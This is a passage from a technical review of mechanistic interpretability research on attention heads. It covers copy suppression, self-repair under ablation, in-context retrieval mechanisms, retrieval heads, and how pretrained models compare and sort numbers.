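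The ablation also tests attention less thoroughly than suppression, because it filters the head's real attention weights and doesn't test how the head computes them. In a stricter experiment, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention using only the part of each query that points towards a predicted token. This preserved 25% of the head's effect, or 61% after adjustments such as grouping related words like "prison" and "prisons". The evidence that the head suppresses what it attends to is therefore stronger than the evidence that a simple prediction signal determines where it attends.

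### Why removing a needed head may change little

Copy suppression can make ablation understate the contribution of the heads it suppresses. Suppose a copying head adds 10 to a logit and a later head responds by subtracting 2, for a total of 8. If we ablate the copying head, the later head has nothing to suppress, so the logit falls to 0. This is a drop of only 8, although the copying head was contributing 10.

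The 10 in this example is the copying head's direct effect, and the drop of 8 is the total effect of removing it. To isolate a direct effect, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) swaps a component's output only just before the final normalisation, where no later component can respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference

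$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. In the example, self-repair is $-8 - (-10) = 2$.

After McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation by later components. Backup name movers compensate differently. They attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, so removing the name movers makes the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it.

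Some compensation comes from normalisation. If $S$ and $S'$ are the final scaling factors before and after the ablation, and no later component responds, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so normalisation amplifies what is left. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 and the head contributes 0.3 to it. If $S/S'$, the ratio of the normalisation scale before ablation to the scale after, is 1.02, rescaling the original logit adds 0.30 and removing the head's rescaled contribution subtracts 0.306, so the logit hardly moves. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They also found neurons in late MLP layers that partly cancel an earlier head's output and do so less when that head is ablated.

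Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair in several model families on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, so researchers can't correct an ablation result by multiplying it by a constant. Self-repair also changes with training; *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that it increased for one GPT-2 name mover during fine-tuning on the indirect-object task. Rushing and Nanda mention that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired, but call this observation anecdotal.

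### Correcting for self-repair

Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the normalisation factors at their original values, patching particular paths, or avoiding zero ablation. For one head in a Pythia model, zero ablation increased the amplification from normalisation on all of the tokens where the head mattered most, and resample ablation did so on 91% of them.

Another correction is to ablate the suspected backups together with the main heads. Gong, Lu and colleagues did this in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) with GPT-2's three name movers and eight documented backups. Removing all eleven heads at once did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

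To find backup heads without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of ablating each head, both in the intact model and after removing the main heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A documented backup ranked above another head chosen at random about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Holding the normalisation factors fixed raised the figure to 98%.

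A high rank still doesn't prove that a head carries out the repair. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the documented backups at their outputs from the intact model, so the backups couldn't compensate. The logit difference fell by 0.57 more than the 0.28 it lost when the backups could respond. In eight models from outside the GPT-2 family, they used the method to complete circuits of induction heads. It did better than choosing random heads in all eight, but better than choosing each model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

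An ablation can also do something other than remove a signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, compare pairs of prompts with opposite answers, such as a true and a false statement. If a component's activation is $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on the other, replacing it with $v$ gives the dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 replaces the activation with its value from the other prompt. Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. Setting it to 5 gives a dose of 0 for both, as intended. Setting it to 0 gives a dose of −5 for the true statement and +5 for the false one. Zero ablation therefore makes the signal five times as large on both prompts and reverses it on the true one.

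Ahmad and colleagues propose that a later component's contribution changes in a straight line with the dose:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A negative $\gamma$ means that the component opposes the signal even before any ablation, as a copy-suppressing head does. Weakening the signal then weakens the opposition, and no dormant backup component has to switch on. In four language models judging true and false statements, 68 of 81 components had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven had negative slopes.

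Ahmad and colleagues present this as a single explanation of self-repair, which Rushing and Nanda had thought unlikely to exist. The results support a narrower conclusion, because three of the ten GPT-2 heads didn't follow the rule, and the other components came from one task and were chosen for their links to words about truth. A straight line also describes how much a component responds but doesn't identify the mechanism, since copy suppression and an MLP neuron that cancels an earlier output could both produce one.

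### Comparing the two heads

The two suppressing heads differ in most respects other than their OV diagonals.

| | Sorting model | Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Same layer as the copying head | After the name movers |
| Query | Current number | Largely the token that earlier components predict |
| Highest attention scores | Numbers slightly above the current one | Earlier copies of the predicted token |
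| OV diagonal | Negative | Negative for nearly all tokens |
| Effect on the output | More confident | Less confident |
| Ablating the suppressing head | Same accuracy, slightly higher loss | Higher loss, with partial compensation by head 11.10 |
| Ablating the copying head | No change in the suppressing head | Less attention to the copied token, and less suppression |

The last row follows from the architecture. In the sorting model, the copying and suppressing heads read the same input, and neither receives the other's output. If the copying head adds 10 to a logit and the suppressing head subtracts 2, removing the copying head lowers their combined contribution by the full 10, from 8 to −2, so there is no self-repair apart from any change in normalisation. In GPT-2, the suppressing head responds to what earlier heads have written, which is the first step in McDougall and colleagues' definition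 and one that the sorting model can't perform.

The two models also differ in their QK tables. Urdshals and Urdshals identified copy suppression in the sorting model partly because the copying and suppressing heads had similar QK tables, but in GPT-2 the tables of the two kinds of head are not similar. When the query is built from a token, head 10.7 usually gives its highest score to that same token. In the name movers, the matching token's median rank was no better than 561st in any version of the table that McDougall and colleagues tried. On the indirect-object task, both kinds of head attend to "Mary", but for different reasons.

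Urdshals and Urdshals apply a similar standard within the sorting task. In some models, including ones trained on lists of three numbers, one OV diagonal was positive and the other negative, but the heads' QK tables differed, so they classified this as a separate arrangement. By that standard, the negative diagonal in GPT-2 isn't enough to establish a match.

The two heads' opposite effects on confidence are less decisive. Most heads in GPT-2 small concentrate the output on fewer tokens, while head 10.7 spreads it out and reduces overconfidence. The sorting model's suppressing head concentrates the output, and Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that both heads calibrate the copying head. A model benefits from more confidence if it is always right and from less if it is often wrong. This reasonably explains why training keeps either head. But almost any component that lowers the loss could fit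 the same explanation, so it doesn't show that the two heads work alike.

Another possible reason for the GPT-2 head, suggested by McDougall and colleagues, is that early heads learn to copy too readily and later heads form to correct them. They found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker examples in Pythia models, but didn't work out the mechanism there. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tracked how three Pythia models, with 160 million to 1 billion weights, performed on the indirect-object task during training. Early on, all three wrongly preferred the repeated name, and the smallest model's accuracy fell to 32%. A set of copying heads contributed to the error, and replacing their outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name improved the logit difference in every model.

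The head that later suppressed the repeated name was almost inactive at that point. In the smallest model, it put less than 1% of its attention on the second mention of the name, compared with 93% at the end of training. Dahiya and Blondin inserted each suppressing head's final weights into the early model, which closed 35% to 68% of the gap to the fully trained model's logit difference.

This order fits the idea that suppression corrects earlier copying, but Dahiya and Blondin don't establish why copying came first or show that these heads attend to the name because other heads predict it. In the sorting model, by contrast, the suppressing head had itself copied numbers earlier in training. Heads in language models can also lower the correct answer's logit without an obvious link to copy suppression. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) describes heads that do this in prompts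 with examples. Compared with heads that promote the correct answer, they attend less to the example answers and more to the text that sets the prompt's format.

The sorting head and head 10.7 therefore share a weight pattern, a negative OV diagonal, but not the mechanism that McDougall and colleagues describe. Findings about how the sorting head affects confidence or responds to ablation don't necessarily hold for GPT-2. A two-layer sorting model would allow a fairer comparison, because a suppressing head in the second layer could read the output of a copying head in the first. On [8, 3, 5, SEP, 3], an investigator could patch the first-layer head so that it promotes 8 instead of 5. The second-layer head's attention should then move from 5 to 8 if it suppresses predictions as head 10.7 does, but stay on 5 if it responds only to the current number.

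## Separating simple copying from other forms of in-context retrieval

Heads that raise the logit of an attended token can work in different ways, as can heads that lower it. When a language model outputs a word from earlier in its prompt, it may be using token-level induction, but it could also have found the word by its meaning, its place in a list or its role in a pattern. These mechanisms produce the same output on most prompts, so to tell them apart, an investigator has to construct inputs on which their outputs differ.

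### What edits to a prompt can show

A model should continue the prompt "Ann has the cup, Bob has the key; Bob has the" with "key". At the final "the", a simple induction head finds two earlier copies of "the", followed by "cup" and "key", and promotes both. Changing the last "Bob" to "Ann" doesn't affect which words the head promotes, so if the model's answer changes to "cup", the model must be using the name.

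Induction with a longer match could still explain the change, because "Ann has the" also appears earlier, followed by "cup". "Who has the key?" is a better question because its answer comes before the repeated words "has the key". A head that promotes whatever followed an earlier match can't produce that answer.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, distinguish three ways to find the answer in such a list:

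- The positional mechanism works out the number of the clause that contains the queried word, then takes the answer from the clause with that number.
- The lexical mechanism keeps the queried word itself and takes the answer from the clause that contains it.
- The reflexive mechanism obtains a pointer to the answer word, then follows the pointer to that word in the prompt.

Reordering the clauses looks like a test for position, but it doesn't work as one. In "Bob has the key, Ann has the cup; Bob has the", the positional mechanism would find that Bob is now in the first clause and still answer "key". All three mechanisms give the right answer on ordinary prompts. To separate them, an investigator has to patch an activation from one prompt into a run on another, and the list needs at least four clauses if every mechanism is to predict a different word:

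- Original: "Ann has the cup, Bob has the key, Cal has the pen, Dan has the map; Dan has the"
- Counterfactual: "Bob has the cup, Ann has the pen, Cal has the key, Dan has the map; Ann has the"

The correct answers are "map" and "pen". The investigator records the residual stream at the last token of the counterfactual, just before the model retrieves the answer, and inserts it at the last token of the original.

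| What the patched activation carries | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| The number of the clause (second) | key |
| The name (Ann) | cup |
| A pointer to "pen" | pen |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | map |

Two confounds remain. A head that matches the three tokens "Ann has the" would also produce "cup", so the question should not repeat the wording of the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoid this by asking questions such as "What does Ann love?" after "Ann loves pie". The output "pen" is also ambiguous, because the patch might have carried over the answer itself instead of a pointer to it.

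To resolve this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the counterfactual so that its answer was a word missing from the original prompt. Patching in an activation could then produce that word only if the activation held the answer itself, because a pointer would have nothing in the prompt to refer to. In Gemma 2 2B, patching the last layer before retrieval didn't produce the missing word, but patching one layer later did. The activation therefore held a pointer at the first of these layers and the answer itself at the second.

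### Position, name and pointer together

With 20 clauses in the list, the positional mechanism controlled the output only near the beginning and the end. In the middle it accounted for about 20% of the model's behaviour. Many of the remaining outputs were words from clauses near the predicted one, which suggests that the model represented the position only roughly.

The other mechanism that made up for this depended on the answer's position in its clause. The model relied mostly on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last, as in "What does Ann love?", and relied on the reflexive one when the answer came first, as in "Who loves pie?". This is because attention only reaches backwards, so at "Ann" in "Ann loves pie", the model can't yet store "pie" for later retrieval.

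Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the logit of the candidate in clause $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms pick out. The positional term is a bell curve whose width depends on the position, while the other two terms each favour a single clause. The researchers fitted the weights to patching results from Gemma 2 2B and compared the formula's predictions with the model's output on held-out combinations of the three clauses. The average similarity was 0.95, where 1 means identical probabilities.

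An account with a single exact position scored only 0.44, below the 0.50 for a uniform guess, mostly because it required the position to be exact. When the positional term could spread over neighbouring clauses, it scored between 0.69 and 0.84 without the other two terms. This is strong evidence against precise lookup by position, but position still explains a good deal.

As Gur-Arieh and colleagues added more filler text between the clauses, up to 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal became more diffuse, especially for early clauses. They suggest this might explain why models often miss information in the middle of a long text.

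In shorter lists, position alone can seem enough to explain how a model retrieves an item. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave Llama 3 70B stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one character believes a container holds. In one pair, the answer to the original story was "coffee", the second drink mentioned. The counterfactual story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, so its answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned.

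Prakash and colleagues patched the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. Patching between layers 34 and 52 changed the output to "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but not the correct answer to either prompt. Patching after layer 56 changed it to "tea" in all 80 test cases. The earlier layers therefore carry the answer's position in the order, and the model retrieves the word between layers 52 and 56. If the earlier layers had carried the character's name, the answer would have stayed "coffee".

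In a mechanism called a lookback, the model copies one piece of reference information to two places. One copy sits beside the stored answer as an address, and the other reaches the end of the question as a pointer. Attention then matches the pointer with the address. A simple induction head needs only one such transfer, from a token to its successor, because the current token supplies the query by itself.

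All 80 cases came from stories that the model had answered correctly, and each story had only two characters. The result fits the 20-clause experiments, in which the positional mechanism worked well at both ends of the list. The mechanism fails in the middle of a list, so stories with only two characters can't test for that failure.

### Retrieval heads in long contexts

Research on long documents usually starts from individual heads instead of stored variables. In Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, the task is to find a "needle", such as a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, in a long and unrelated text. A head copies a needle token if it attends most to that token while the model outputs the same token. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies, then

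$$\text{retrieval score of } h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with contexts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They call a head a retrieval head if its average exceeds 0.1, which was true of about 3–6% of heads. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, reduced every model's score on the needle test to less than 50 out of 100, while masking random heads lowered it much less. In Mistral 7B, masking retrieval heads also lowered the score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%.

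This score doesn't rule out token-level induction. Once the model has written "eating a", an ordinary induction head would attend to "sandwich" in the needle and raise its logit, which meets both conditions. The first word of the answer is a better test, as long as the end of the question doesn't repeat the words just before the answer in the text.

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) uses a test closer to this. The needle is "The secret passphrase is" followed by a random code, and the question is "What is the secret passphrase?" At the position where the answer begins, the detector records how often each head attends most to the needle. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 4–9% of heads scored above 0.1. Masking the 87 heads found in OLMo 2 reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect.

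The masking result shows that OLMo 2 needs at least some of the heads in this set, but which heads are in the set depends on the detector. Bayram also scored heads by their attention from the answer's own tokens back to the needle. In Qwen2.5 7B, only 22% of the heads selected by at least one of the two methods were selected by both. *DySCO* (2026) ranks heads by their attention from the question to the relevant context and doesn't require them to copy anything. Two papers on "retrieval heads" may therefore have removed mostly different heads.

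The active heads also change from one output token to the next. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied Wu and colleagues' definition to each token separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads met the definition at each step, and 238 of the 1,024 heads met it at least once. Masking the active heads at each step destroyed retrieval almost completely, while masking the same number from a fixed list did less damage. This comparison favours the changing set, because the researchers chose its heads after seeing which token the model was about to output.

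Lin and colleagues also argue that the active heads don't come from a larger fixed pool, because their overlap with the 100 highest-scoring heads was only 0.12, measured as the number of shared heads divided by the number that appear in at least one set. With 13 active heads and a list of 100, the overlap can't exceed 0.13, so 0.12 means nearly all the active heads were on the list. A long enough fixed list can therefore capture retrieval in this model, which would also explain why masking 50 to 90 heads in other models had such large effects.

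Heads found at one context length seem to matter at others. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes text and images. In contexts of 100,000 to 131,000 tokens, masking the heads found in 8,000-token contexts reduced accuracy to 9.1% for text and 0% for images.

None of these scores shows how a retrieval head finds the passage. The head's query could contain a name, a position or a pointer, and in each case its attention would land on the same word. An investigator still needs counterfactual pairs like the one about Ann and Dan to learn which of the three the head uses.

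### Copying words instead of tokens

The information that a head copies can also vary. A tokenizer may split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", and a token-level induction head would copy these pieces one at a time. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, describe a second group of heads that copy the whole word. They found them as follows:

1. Write a sequence of random tokens followed by "waxwing". Then repeat the random tokens and add the first piece, "w".
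2. Make an altered prompt by replacing everything before the repetition with other random tokens.
3. Run the first prompt and record a head's output at the last random token, just before the final "w".
4. Insert this output at the same position in the altered prompt and measure how much the probability of "ax" rises after "w".

A head that copies only the next token would raise the probability of "w" at the patched position but should not affect "ax" one step later. Feucht and colleagues looked for token-copying heads by replacing the word with random tokens and measuring the effect on the next token. They also checked whether any heads copy several arbitrary tokens at once. The largest effects on a random token two steps ahead were at most a third of those for real words.

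When the next word has several tokens, token-copying heads tend to attend to its first token, while word-copying heads tend to attend to its last. The standard prefix-matching score would therefore miss many word-copying heads.

Ablation separated the groups more clearly. Feucht and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a list of ten words and asked for a second list that copied the words, translated them, or gave synonyms or antonyms. They replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with those heads' average outputs on ordinary text.

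| Task | Token-copying heads removed | Word-copying heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Little change | Large drop |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

Models could still copy English words after either ablation because each group of heads can do it alone. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token-copying heads from Llama 2 7B and asked it to copy a sentence exactly, it paraphrased the sentence. After the same ablation, Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop in a shorter form instead of copying it.

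To test what the word-copying heads carry, Feucht and colleagues recorded the heads' outputs while the model translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, then inserted them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model output the Chinese word for "child". Patching function-vector heads between translation prompts instead changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. Transferring the meaning worked best with about 80 of the model's 1,024 heads, so the meaning isn't confined to a few of them. The separation between the two groups was weaker for single-token words.

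### Copying a role in a pattern

A pattern can recur with different tokens. In "cat dog cat, sun hat", the next word should be "sun", because the first example begins and ends with the same word. A token-level induction head at "hat" has no earlier "hat" to match. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 70B answered 95% of such problems correctly after two examples with random words.

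Their counterfactual pairs distinguish a word from its role. In a shortened form with one example, such a pair would be:

- "cat dog cat, sun hat", where the rule is to repeat the first word
- "dog cat cat, hat sun", where the rule is to repeat the second word

The correct answer to both prompts is "sun". If an activation from the second prompt carries the word "sun", inserting it into the first prompt does not change the answer. If it carries the role "second word", the answer to the first prompt should change to "hat". Yang and colleagues found heads in the middle layers that had the second effect at the last position, and called them symbolic induction heads. Earlier heads seem to assign roles to the words in the examples, and later heads turn the predicted role back into a word. Yang and colleagues call these later heads "retrieval heads" too, but identified them by patching on this task,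 not by the needle test.

As Yang and colleagues removed the symbolic induction heads with the largest patching effects, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Removing heads with small effects from the same layers lowered it by a similar amount only when almost all heads were gone. Their evidence that symbolic induction heads are separate from ordinary induction heads is a correlation of 0.13 between the patching effects and prefix-matching scores. Most heads score close to zero on both measures, so the low correlation doesn't prove their conclusion that the two groups share no heads. They also report a correlation of 0.82 between the patching effects and function-vector scores, but they computed those scores on the same two rules, which makes a close match more likely.

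### Copying a function

In the prompt "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", the examples imply that the answer is 7, which doesn't appear in the prompt, so no form of copying can produce it. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) used path patching to study this task in Gemma 2 9B, with ordinary sums such as "1+1=2" as the counterfactual input.

Ye and colleagues found an arrangement that resembles the two-head induction mechanism. Previous-token heads at each example's answer attend to the preceding "=", where the model has already prepared the ordinary sum. The researchers infer that these heads record the difference between the expected and the actual answer. A second group of heads at the final "=", which they call function induction heads, attends to the earlier answers and adds the instruction to increase the sum by one.

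A token-level induction head would also attend there, since each answer follows an earlier "=". We therefore need to look at the heads' outputs, rather than their attention patterns, to distinguish the two mechanisms. When Ye and colleagues added the outputs of nine such heads to prompts such as "2=2, 3=", the logit for 4 rose. Individual heads contributed different parts of the change. For example, one promoted the input plus one, and another suppressed the input itself.

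For the ablation, they replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with those from a run on ordinary sums. Accuracy on the altered task fell from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. The same six heads also mattered when the model had to add two instead of one, shift letters in the alphabet or shift the answers to multiple-choice questions. In the last two tasks, the model still got some answers right without these heads, so other components must also contribute.

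The circuit Ye and colleagues propose doesn't fully meet the criteria of faithfulness and completeness. They searched for it using prompts with four examples, where the model solved only 33% of the problems, but tested it on prompts with sixteen. They claim only to have found a case of function induction for shifts, not a general mechanism for any function.

### When researchers call a mechanism the same across models

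Wu and colleagues call retrieval heads universal because every model they tested, from four families, had some. They also make the stronger claim that a model derived from another, such as a version trained further on long texts, uses the same retrieval heads as its base model. Their evidence is that the two models' head scores correlate above 0.8, compared with less than 0.1 for models from different families. They attribute the low figure to different training recipes. But the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so two models trained separately could have equivalent heads and still show no correlation.

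A comparison between model families therefore has to repeat the intervention in each one. Feucht and colleagues ran their ablations on four models. In all four, removing word-copying heads did more damage to tasks that depend on meaning, but the effect of removing token-copying heads was less clear in Pythia 6.9B. Ye and colleagues repeated their path patching in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral and found all three groups of heads in each. In Mistral, the signals were weaker for the last group, which seems to combine information just before the output. Bayram masked retrieval heads in OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 with similar results.

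Researchers studying bound entities can compare models without matching their heads, because they can use the counterfactual pairs to predict which word should appear after a patch. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture of mechanisms in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion weights. They tested all nine models on two tasks, but only Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B on all ten tasks. The layer where retrieval begins differed between models but stayed the same across tasks within each model. Prakash and colleagues repeated their experiments in Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 405B.

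## What is known about ordering and comparison in pretrained models

There seems to be no circuit-level study of how a language model pretrained on text sorts a list or finds its largest or smallest number. Researchers have identified sorting algorithms only in small models that they trained to sort. In pretrained models, they have measured how well the models sort and traced a few operations that a successor query might use, such as comparing two numbers or selecting the list items that meet a condition. It is still unknown whether a model combines these operations when it sorts.

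### Sorting accuracy without tools

In *SortBench*, Herbold (2025) asked seven language models to sort lists of 2 to 256 items and return only the sorted list. Herbold gave each output an order score, which fell with the share of all pairs and of neighbouring pairs that were out of order, and a faithfulness score, which fell with the share of items that the model dropped or added. Herbold averaged the two scores and lowered the average if the output wasn't a valid list. Longer lists counted for more, with lists of 256 items making up half of the total.

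The table shows five of the models on the easiest items, which were integers and decimals from 0 to 1,000 and English words.

| Model | Order | Faithfulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.997 | 0.970 | 0.984 |
| GPT-4o | 0.986 | 0.955 | 0.931 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.998 | 0.912 | 0.862 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.989 | 0.709 | 0.727 |
| DeepSeek-r1 70B | 0.823 | 0.694 | 0.562 |

The order score ignores the input, so a model that answered [1, 2, 3] to every prompt would get a perfect order score. Llama 3.1 wrote its items in nearly perfect order but often omitted some or added others that weren't in the input. For someone testing an algorithm, omissions and additions are different errors. A successor query that attends too far ahead skips a number and leaves the rest in order. A head that only copies listed numbers can't add one that isn't in the list. The faithfulness score averages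 omissions and additions, so it can't distinguish them.

With up to eight items, the differences between models weren't statistically significant. At 16 items, o3-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than the other models, and at 256 Llama's scores dropped sharply. Performance also depended on the type of item. GPT-4o had trouble with negative numbers and long lists of random letters, and Llama often dropped minus signs. When asked to alphabetize number words such as "one" and "three", o3-mini often converted them to numerals and sorted those.

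These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have published comparable scores by length for the frontier models of 2026. *SEPO* (2026), a paper on improving prompts, reports a more recent result for a small model. With an optimised prompt, Llama 3.1 8B correctly sorted 79% of lists of up to five words, but only 31% of lists of 16 or more. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that each step gets harder. If every word carried the same independent risk of error and the short lists averaged four words, we would expect the model to sort about 39% of 16-word lists and 31% of 20-word lists correctly.

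Reasoning models complicate the question further because they can do part of the sorting in text before they answer. Herbold found that DeepSeek-r1 sometimes compared words letter by letter, or wrote out the list many times and checked it for errors. An account of how attention heads choose the next item in a single pass wouldn't describe this procedure, even if the final list were correct.

### Comparing two numbers

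The best-studied example of comparison in a pretrained model is in GPT-2 small. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which any number from 33 upwards can sensibly complete. Across 10,000 sentences, the total probability the model assigned to years after the starting year was on average 81.7 percentage points higher than the total for all other years.

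Hanna and colleagues traced this behaviour by path patching from sentences whose start year ended in 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, so the model predicts years that are too early. The circuit they found has seven attention heads and the last four MLP layers. When the rest of the model received the 01 sentences, the circuit still produced a difference of 72.7 points. When only the circuit received them, the difference fell to −36.6 points.

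The MLP layers in this circuit make the comparison, not the heads. At the last position, the heads attend to "32" and raise the logit for "32" itself, a wrong answer. Two of the MLP layers then raise the logits of the years above 32, and the last MLP layer raises the logits of roughly the first 50 of those years. In the MLP layer that Hanna and colleagues examined most closely, the ten most important neurons together nearly compute "greater than", though no single neuron does. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports a similar division of labour in GPT-J, where the heads that attend to the two numbers write mainly to MLP layers.

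A language model that sorted this way would need its attention heads, and those heads would pass a test for copying. But the claim that the heads select the next number would still be false, because the MLP layers would select it.

Like a successor query, the greater-than circuit starts from a current number and favours larger ones, but it has no list to choose from. Given the list [8, 3, 5] and the current number 3, it would favour 4, 5, 6 and so on. If other heads also raised the logits of the listed numbers, both 5 and 8 would stand out, and the model would still need a way to put 5 first. GPT-2 does give less probability to years more than 15 or 20 after the start year, but Hanna and colleagues think this reflects how long wars and dynasties usually last.

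On a rising series such as "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17", which looks more like a sorted list, the year-span circuit alone kept 67.8% of GPT-2's performance. Adding another MLP layer and two more heads raised this to 90.3%. For a falling series, GPT-2 spread its predictions about equally on both sides of the last number. When a sentence gave the end year and left the start year to be filled in, the model used the same circuit and wrongly predicted later years. An investigator who tested only ascending lists could therefore mistake a tendency to predict larger numbers for sorting.

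Larger models can also give correct comparisons for the wrong reason. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" Larger countries tend to appear more often in the training text (the correlation between log area and log frequency is 0.62), so a model can often answer correctly by naming the one that appears more often.

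At each stage of training, Chan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the model's choice from how often each country had appeared so far, its position in the question and its true area. They judged each feature's importance by how much accuracy the regression lost without it. They first trained models with 163 million weights on ordinary text and varied the share of added comparison sentences. With a share of 0.1%, frequency was the best predictor early on, then position, then the true values. With 0.01% or less, the models never got past the position stage, and with 1% they skipped that stage. The stages appeared in the same order in OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion weights, although some tasks and model sizes lacked a stage.

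The regression shows which features predict the model's answers, but not where or how the model compares the areas. The task also differs from sorting a list of numbers because the areas aren't in the prompt, so the model has to recall them. The regression still suggests that a model that appears to sort might instead be favoring common numbers or numbers at a particular position in the list.

### The next item in a fixed series

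*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes attention heads that find the next member of a fixed series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" or "2" after "1", rather than the next number present in a list.

To identify successor heads, Gould and colleagues run a token's embedding through the first MLP layer, then multiply the result by the head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix. The head passes for that token if the next item in the series gets a higher logit than any other item in it. A head counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens in eight series, which include the numbers up to 200, days, months and letters. They found successor heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

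The heads seem to use the same code for position in different series. In Pythia 1.4B, Gould and colleagues found a feature shared by "2", "32", "172", "February" and "second". They also trained a linear probe, a simple readout from the model's activations, to identify the last digit of a number. When they applied it to the other seven series, it correctly identified the last digit of the position for 94 of 102 tokens.

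A successor head's OV table looks like a copying head's table with the diagonal shifted by one. Which token it promotes depends only on the token it attends to. When it attends to 3 in [8, 3, 5], it promotes 4, which isn't in the list, instead of 5. It gives the right answer only when the gap between the attended number and the next one in sorted order is 1. A model could therefore sort consecutive numbers, or all seven days of the week, with a successor head and no successor query.

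Successor heads could also appear in a sorting experiment for a reason unrelated to sorting. Gould and colleagues found that these heads help predict the next number in a numbered list. If a model numbers its sorted items, ablating a successor head might disrupt the numbering without affecting their order.

Reciting a fixed series may explain some errors in larger models. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4.1 put some of the US presidents in chronological order. With up to ten names, it never added or omitted one. With 40 names, 85% of its answers included presidents who weren't in the prompt. The paper suggests that the model may recite the complete list it learned in training. The errors fit this explanation, because when few presidents are missing from the prompt, the next name on the complete list is usually the right one. But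 the test only measured outputs, and Gould and colleagues didn't include presidents in their series, so there is no evidence that successor heads cause these errors.

### Selecting items from a list

Other heads do depend on what is in the list. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, gave Llama-70B a list of things followed by a request such as "find the fruit". They then tested whether certain heads carry the condition "is a fruit" in their queries:

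1. Run the model on a list with a request for the fruit, and record the heads' queries at the end of the prompt.
2. Run it on a different list with a request for a vehicle, but insert the recorded queries.
3. Check whether the model now prefers the fruit in the second list to every other item.

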